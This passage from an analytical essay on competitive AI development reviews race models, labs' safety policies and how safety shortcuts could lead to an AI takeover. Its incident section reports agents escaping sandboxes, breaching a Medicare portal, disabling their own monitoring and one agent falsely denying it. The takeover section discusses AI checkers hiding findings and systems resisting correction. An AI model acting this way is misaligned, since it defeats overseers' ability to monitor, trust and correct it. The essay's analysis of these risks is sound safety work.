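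More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a shortcut is more likely to change the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that public information is usually safer than private information, unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous when decisiveness (m) rises above 6, though the added risk can be slight. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the original formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent with either public or private information.

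Two states that know they are evenly matched have a strong motive to cut corners on safety only if doing so improves their chances of winning. Once luck plays a larger part in who wins, both quickly return to caution. When each state knows only its own capability, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak but can't tell how far ahead their rival is. They keep taking risks even when luck matters more.

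Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The boast might have discouraged the United States if there had been proof, but without it American planners believed they were far behind and built in a hurry. By 1961 they had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The example supports the claim about information better than the claim about safety, since a country can build many missiles without building them carelessly.

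Their example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and success looked achievable. American spending on the bomb reached 0.4 per cent of national income in 1944, and the scientists went ahead with the first test although some of them still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The United States had also entered the war by 1942, which probably explains much of the change.

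For AI, the argument would mean that publishing each contestant's progress helps while nobody knows which methods will work, and is more dangerous near the end of the race, when everyone does. Decisiveness is high if the main remaining step is to run a known method on more chips.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a state that eventually loses may still have run dangerous tests on the way. Suppose the winner's precautions count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. With maximum enmity and no information, each state's safety is γ times what it was under the earlier assumption, unless it had reached the maximum of 1. If both states' precautions count equally, safety halves. Each state bears the full loss of speed from its own caution, but part of the benefit now goes to its rival.

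### When a laggard gambles

In the public version of the original model, a large gap is always good for safety, because the leader has time to be careful. In a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) showed that the laggard can make a large gap more dangerous.

In their model, two states move up through three levels of knowledge, with some chance of reaching the next level in each period. In any period, a state can wait or deploy. A state at the first level can deploy only the strongest version it can build, so it takes the full risk. A state at the second level can deploy its strongest version or a weaker one that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, the technology is safe.

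The laggard's choice depends on how bad losing would be and whether its crude technology has a real chance of winning. If losing would be very bad and the chance of winning is high, the laggard gambles on the crude technology. Catching up would let it get the same performance from a version it understands, so a tie is safer than a gap. If losing would be only moderately bad, or the crude technology is nearly useless, the laggard waits. It then becomes dangerous only when it draws level and both states have something worth deploying, which makes a gap safer. If losing would matter little enough, or the crude technology's chance of winning is low enough, both states can wait until the technology is safe.

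Stafford and colleagues favor reducing enmity over having other countries help the laggard catch up or the leader pull away, depending on the case. In their model, lower enmity never makes a disaster more likely, while changing the gap between leader and laggard can raise or lower the risk.

They also found that safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity (0.3), if the strongest version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state deploys while there is a gap between them, and both choose the weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both deploy their strongest version at every stage. A research breakthrough that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Economists call this risk compensation, as when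 drivers with better brakes drive faster. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who would have deployed the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer only lowers the chance of disaster.

### Does the number of competitors matter?

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually raises the risk, but lowers it when each team's information is private and capability matters a lot, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five.

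*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) argued that the risk is highest with two competitors. The model assumes that all the developers' systems survive to compete with one another and that the least restrained developer sets the risk for everyone. With many rivals, a slightly stronger system does little to change who wins, so developers gain less by loosening restrictions. But under Polborn's formula, two is the most dangerous number only if each competitor values winning no more than avoiding the catastrophe. If each values winning ten times as much, the incentive to loosen restrictions is about 28 per cent stronger with five competitors than with two.

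A year later, Polborn reached the opposite conclusion from different assumptions, this time with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. As the pool is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe rises. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe, so it has little to lose by staying in and trying to win. Tan's "suicide region" rests on the same reasoning.

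Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses numbers meant to be realistic to model the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to cross this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. With two labs racing, the chance is 53 per cent, and with four or five it is 81 per cent. Halving the decisiveness of the contest for three labs cuts the chance to 49 per cent.

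Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set decisiveness at the value that makes three labs race that fast. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, but the model offers an explanation of why labs would go so fast. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, but that and ordinary impatience would explain only a small fraction of the speed. Most of the rest comes from the wish to win customers from the other two labs. As in Stafford and colleagues' model, better safety research helps less than one would hope. If safety work became 25 per cent more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. In the model the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent.

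On balance, adding competitors lowers safety in these models. The main exceptions require either that competitors value the prize less than they fear catastrophe, or that secrecy is combined with a strong advantage for skill. Having fewer developers would also concentrate power, a drawback that none of these models includes.

### When rivals can watch and respond

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once, but real companies can watch each other and change course. This makes it valuable to know whether a rival has actually stopped, too.

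*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good, where each step forward risks permanently ending both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If news travels too slowly, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to stop in time, and one possible equilibrium is that both race until disaster strikes. Even two sensible firms race to disaster if each thinks the other is quite likely to be a fanatic who never stops. When the firms trust each other moderately, faster news can do harm at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop before it does.

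In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race forever. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. If the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. This contrasts with the risk compensation in the two models above. The result assumes that firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. In practice, a firm that underestimates the danger would race in conditions that call for restraint.

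Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm that can hide its best systems until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. This is compatible with the information hazard, which arises in a single, final sprint, where learning that a rival is close behind encourages a firm to take shortcuts. In a long contest, firms can hold back only if they can see their rivals doing the same.

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan admits that publication in practice falls short of this, because releases come late, labs keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read the results too. In Gan's model, audits alone would leave the race as fast as before. This applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies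 signed in September 2026, because it commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

### What people did when they played

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as such models assume. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps and immediately paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize but risked losing everything. That risk rose with its share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

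The researchers had publicly predicted that players would be more cautious at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied a rival's recklessness. If the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

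The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices, and then barely (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the pattern reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more reckless. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. The setback also hit only the player who caused it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the shared catastrophe central to Armstrong's model. It does suggest that people respond more to what a rival does than to the size of a stated risk.

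Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven language models on the same game and on versions with up to five players. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected winnings, and describing the same game differently could change its choices. Models that played unsafely about equally often also reacted quite differently to their rivals. Such simulations are poor evidence about how companies would behave, though they could matter more if companies leave such decisions to AI.

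### What the models leave out

A laggard in these models can cut corners, wait or lose, but it can't attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that rivals may use force to prevent a shift in power, but set that danger aside to study accidents. The omission matters most when the gap is wide. A wide gap is the safest case in the public version of Armstrong's model, because the leader can be careful and still win. But a nuclear-armed laggard that sees the gap growing and expects to lose everything may have more reason to strike than one that is almost level.

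The models also assume that nothing is stolen. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, was one of the most common events across its games. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Theft would directly lower the leader's safety. With maximum enmity and public information, a leader one point ahead takes no risk. If a thief closes the gap to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Security against theft would therefore count as a safety measure even if the thief never used what it stole.

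Finally, most of the models assume that safety work only slows a team down, a burden Tan calls an "alignment tax". But some safety work also makes a system more useful, for example by making it follow instructions more reliably. A small change to Armstrong's model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit. The gain from a shortcut then halves, and the first formula becomes s = 2μ/(en). For five teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, safety doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and the risk of disaster falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

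Work that reduces the time and money that safety takes could therefore do more good in a race than urging developers to be careful. It would help less with dangers that never show up in ordinary use, such as misalignment in a system that behaves well, because looking for hidden misalignment takes time and computing power and attracts no customers if none is found.

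## From safety shortcuts to an AI takeover

Outsiders can't see how much testing AI companies skip, so they can't directly check whether competition has made the companies as careless as the formal models predict. But the companies publish safety policies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their promises depend on what their rivals do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It listed capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people build biological weapons, and the safeguards each would require. If a model gained one of these capabilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. Eleven other companies then adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's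 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models with such capabilities without adequate safeguards.

The promise had an escape clause from the start. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was so reckless that global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund note that the second version, in October 2024, made this much easier. Anthropic could now loosen its restrictions if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

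OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but in 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

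Judging whether a company can relax its safety rules by the effect on overall risk is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Once one company has released a dangerous system, a second such system may add little to the total risk, so each company can honestly conclude that relaxing its own rules changes almost nothing. Standards could then fall across the industry even if each company stayed a little stricter than the rival it was responding to.

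In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the commitment to pause. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

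Anthropic gave competition as one reason for the change. Its Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. It wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. It also cited a RAND report's finding that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so could force it to pay for costly safeguards or stop.

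In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They also point out that it did not lower any safeguard already in place. It gave up promises about future models, including a commitment to protect model weights against thieves working for a powerful state. But Williams and Freund think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

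The evidence of competitive motives is weaker for late or missing safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which reports on safety tests, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. A race could explain both, but neither company gave competition as its reason.

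Even a detailed report can be hard to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research relies substantially on evidence that is not public. Anthropic has since begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees.

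### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents carry out tasks on their own, using computers and the internet. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

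Other cases happened inside the company. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training again in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission.

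In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic had also disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

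These incidents were a long way from a takeover. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and may be very costly to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent and as severe as human extinction. On this scale, an incident like the Medicare breach looks like a deviation, and several more things would have to go wrong before it led to a permanent loss of control.

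### How a shortcut could become a takeover

The path to a takeover would start with too little time for testing. To find hidden misalignment, developers need tests that a model can't easily recognise as tests. Safety testing is already struggling to keep up. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models really help people make biological weapons, and found that stronger models were available by the time studies like this were complete. In 2024 it extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods.

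Developers also make mistakes that could create a fault in a model or hide one. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's August report and lists problems including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, leaving agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored, and grading that affected the model's written reasoning. If training rewards reasoning for looking good, a model may learn to write reassuring reasoning, and the people reading it lose one of their best ways of noticing a problem. These faults are documented, but nobody has shown that competition caused them.

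The next step is for AI to do the safety research on newer AI. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and by AI systems. No human staff could read that much, and a company in a race has even more reason to automate the work. But an AI checker might have the same blind spots as the system it is checking, since the same company probably trained both in similar ways, and in the worst case it would hide what it found.

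Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may one day do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while also being good at deception, so developers would have to treat key evidence as suspect. Systems used inside an AI company could also influence how their successors are trained. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring are the closest thing to present-day evidence, since they show that an AI system can interfere with the tools meant to watch it. But the reports on those agents don't show any of them pursuing a lasting plan or trying to shape a successor, which the dangerous form of this step would require.

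Meanwhile, competition would push companies and governments to use AI widely before they understood its faults. According to Stix and colleagues, the damage a faulty system can do depends on where people use it (for instance in a power grid or an army), what it can reach (such as the internet or a bank account), and what it may do without asking. Waiting for approval slows an agent down, so a company has a commercial reason to loosen each of these limits, and its customers may want it to. The effects can take months to come out, as in the Medicare case, where the agent acted in June and the Australian government didn't know until September.

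Stix and colleagues expect this to end in a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction in a system with no bad goals.

In the last step, people fail to correct a faulty AI system. Normally they notice a fault, switch the system off, and repair or replace it. But they may not notice the fault if the safety reports come from other AI systems that are also faulty. Switching the system off becomes disruptive once hospitals, companies and armies depend on it, and a government may refuse to do so if its rival's systems are still running. Repair is also unreliable if engineers need help from similar systems.

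A misaligned system might also resist correction. Katzke and Futerman explain that a sufficiently intelligent system could seek power in pursuit of almost any goal, because most goals are easier to achieve if it has more resources and isn't switched off. If such a system were more capable than the people trying to stop it, they might never regain control. This part is conjecture. No existing system has made itself impossible to correct, and in 2026 OpenAI could still stop its models and pause their training.

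Stix and colleagues nevertheless think that a society in this state would be very unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, even if researchers solved alignment, because malfunctions would still happen occasionally. They do not estimate how likely it is, and the conclusion depends on how the danger changes over time. A constant 1 per cent chance each year would give a chance of about 63 per cent over a century. If the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and halved each year as people learned, the total would never exceed about 2 per cent. The argument is a good reason to keep working on safety after systems seem well behaved, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

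A takeover of this kind needs all four steps to happen, but the steps aren't independent. If they were, and each had an even chance, the whole path would have a chance of about 6 per cent. But a company under enough pressure to cut its testing short is also more likely to automate its checks and loosen its agents' permissions, and a fault that gets through the first test makes every later one less reliable.

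### Why a prize worth racing for may be harder to control

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence is worth racing for should also think it is especially dangerous. Racers usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a system that escaped control could overpower every army, including that of the state that built it.

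They also think the same assumption, that the winner could dominate everyone else, makes loss of control more likely. To beat every army and every rival AI system, even if several rivals joined forces, the winning system would probably need to improve extremely fast around the time it became superintelligent. Control methods are most likely to fail during such a leap, since a method that works on one system may fail on another that is many times more capable, and engineers would have little time to invent a new one. Racing would then move money and people away from control research just when it was most needed.

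The first half of this argument is nearly true by definition. The second half depends on fast progress being harder to control, which is plausible but not certain. If AI could speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, a sudden leap would bring better methods of control along with the danger. The argument also gives no estimate of the risk, only a reason to think it is higher than it would otherwise be. Someone who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of losing control of a slowly improving AI could accept that a rapidly improving one is ten times as dangerous and still want to race.

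The argument has more force against a government that already thinks the risk is substantial. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States builds because a 10 per cent chance of losing control is lower than a 20 per cent chance of disaster if it waits. If the racers' own assumptions imply that the chance of losing control is 25 per cent, waiting becomes the better choice. The risk of waiting would stay at 20 per cent, because that figure already counts any Chinese superintelligence as a disaster, whether or not China controls it.

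### Why competition might not end this way

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Customers want an agent to do what it was told, and an agent that breaks into a government website creates legal and commercial problems for the company that sold it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

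Amodei thinks competition can improve safety, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became more interested in those practices. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and rivals can copy published safety techniques. He also expects careful developers' systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

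Some of the evidence supports Amodei. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of the first one, and several governments now require developers to publish such documents. Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because its own policy required them before it could release certain models. But Anthropic also led the way in promising to pause, then withdrew that promise when it thought its rivals would not follow. Amodei himself says that competition driving safety down is "very real". His evidence about recruits is his own recollection.

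The companies have also slowed down even where models of the race predict they won't. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. According to Lotz, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage. The slowdown is evidence against the idea that no company can ever slow down alone, although by then each knew that the others had publicly endorsed a slower pace.

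The market rewards safety that customers can see, so it may do little about hidden misalignment. It may even reward traits that can lead agents to misbehave. Persistence, for example, makes an agent useful, but OpenAI's best guess is that it also led two of its agents to tamper with their monitoring.

Misalignment may also prove fairly easy to fix, which is another reason for optimism. The incidents of 2026 can be read as agents trying too hard to finish a task, a fault engineers can measure and train against. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic, working as alignment researchers, had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced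 researchers. If this works on the most powerful models, AI that speeds up the race could also speed up safety work.

The agents succeeded on problems where a test could show whether a method worked. Much of alignment research has no such test, and someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures that skill by having a model choose between two safety proposals and comparing its choice with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, or on about 55 pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would match the experts on about 46 pairs, and would do at least as well as the model about 4 per cent of the time. The chance of a lucky score is higher than that because this was the best of several models.

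Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, she found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored below it. The test is small, and the humans' 77 per cent suggests that experts often disagree about what good safety research looks like. But these results are a serious problem for any plan to let AI decide how to align its successors. A model that fixes known faults well but can't tell which unknown ones matter would improve AI's apparent safety faster than its actual safety.

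### Spending a lead on safety

Only the company in the lead can pause for a while without losing the race. In Armstrong's model, a leader facing a bitter rival takes exactly as much care as its lead allows. In practice, a leader could use the pause to study its newest AI model, improve its security, and have its best AI systems work on safety before letting them build anything stronger.

Anthropic has written a version of this into its policy. The policy covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic develops such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor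 with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse.

These commitments don't cover the most dangerous case, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards, so neither promise applies. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing, and it delayed training in November, but it has not promised to pause. It also has to judge its own lead while its rivals keep their best systems secret.

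The time gained from a delay depends on what the company stops doing. Along with delaying its next model, Anthropic adopted an experimental rule that for 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research during the wait, which gives that work a short head start. Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project estimated that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that if this applied to every improvement in a model from January 2027, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by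 about three and a half to five months.

By contrast, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay can still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix its security. But a company that announces a pause may give up little of its lead, and the length of the pause is a poor measure of how much it gives up.

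A single company also has a much smaller lead to use for safety than a country does. If three American firms are within weeks of one another, none of them can stop for long, even if all three are many months ahead of China. A government could slow all three together and use the whole national lead for safety. Lifland would go further, pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the United States resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

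Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead long enough for careful safety work is also long enough to frighten the rival, giving it more reason to attack. In a closer race, the rival has less reason to attack because it thinks it can still win, but the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Even if a lead lasts, its value depends on the research done with it. If AI systems can do good safety research, a few months near the end of the race could produce as much as years of earlier human work, so a leader should save its lead for then. If they still can't tell good safety research from bad, those months will produce little more than a few months of human work, and starting early matters more.

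## How a lead could become dominance by the winner

A leader could also use its lead to pull further ahead, until no rival could catch up or resist. Those who urge the United States to race want it to gain this kind of dominance and fear that China will instead. Either country would have to do far more than build the best AI to get there.

### What the winner would need

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination", and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea well known. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition by another researcher, Coates, under which a country has the advantage if it can get the outcomes it wants through every lever of power and stay in that position indefinitely.

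Dominance requires much more than being the strongest country. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe. American leaders also chose not to use all their power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that these leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and that they did not want to look like the aggressor.

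To dominate its rivals through AI, a country would have to widen a small lead into a very large one, use its better AI to gain military or economic power, and overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It would have to do all this before those rivals caught up or attacked because they feared defeat.

### How a small lead could grow

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it builds AI that makes its research ten times faster. In the next six months, it makes five years of progress at the old pace. Its rival makes six months of progress and reaches the point where its own research speeds up tenfold. The table shows the progress of both in years at the old pace, counted from the rival's starting point.

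| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 12 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

The gap peaks at the original lead multiplied by the speed-up. If research becomes ten times faster, a lead of three weeks grows to about seven months, a lead of three months to two and a half years, and a lead of six months to five years. AI changes a lot in five years. ChatGPT, for example, did not exist five years before December 2026.

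In calendar time, though, the rival never falls more than six months behind, because it goes through the same speed-up six months after the leader. The gap therefore matters only if the leader can use those months to do something the rival can't undo. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks the leader could. He writes that a lead of "mere months" might mean one side has substantially superhuman systems while the other has roughly human-level ones.

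The gap stays at five years only if both sides continue at the same constant speed. If research keeps accelerating, the gap grows, because it equals the progress the leader made in the last six months. At twenty times the old pace, the gap would be ten years. If the leader runs into hard limits instead, the rival closes the gap in six months.

An advantage in computing power could also keep the trailing country from catching up. The United States had about five times as much as China in 2025. If the speed of automated research depended only on computing power, China's research would run at twice the ordinary speed when America's ran at ten times. The gap would then widen by eight years of ordinary progress every year.

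### How much of the research AI already does

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

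These numbers are a long way from a tenfold speed-up. If AI did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.9 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90 per cent of the work. The real speed-up is probably smaller than 1.9 for now, because the 46 per cent covers only tasks of one length that staff chose to hand over, and researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run. But this estimate leaves out the extra work that large numbers of agents can do, including experiments that no person would have had time for.

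OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's chief scientist had described the dangers of AI speeding up AI research and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Some evidence suggests that progress has already sped up. In November, OpenAI published figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. Using these figures, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and its training run,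 would suggest a slowdown. But the figures cover only one company and one kind of text, and the sudden improvement may have causes other than AI doing the research.

The cause of an acceleration matters because a new training method can speed up progress without making the next advance come any sooner. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on several measures when companies began to train models to reason at length and gave them more computing power to do so. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools.

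The AI Futures Project thinks automation is close anyway. All the contributors to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The contributors put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Forecasts that move this far on one estimate could move back just as quickly, but OpenAI's task results and METR's calculation also point towards early automation.

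None of this shows that one leader would pull away. Anthropic's models also do research on future models; otherwise its 14-day wait would have no purpose. If several companies automated their research within weeks of one another, the gap between them would grow to months at most. A large gap is more likely between countries.

### How a lead could leak away

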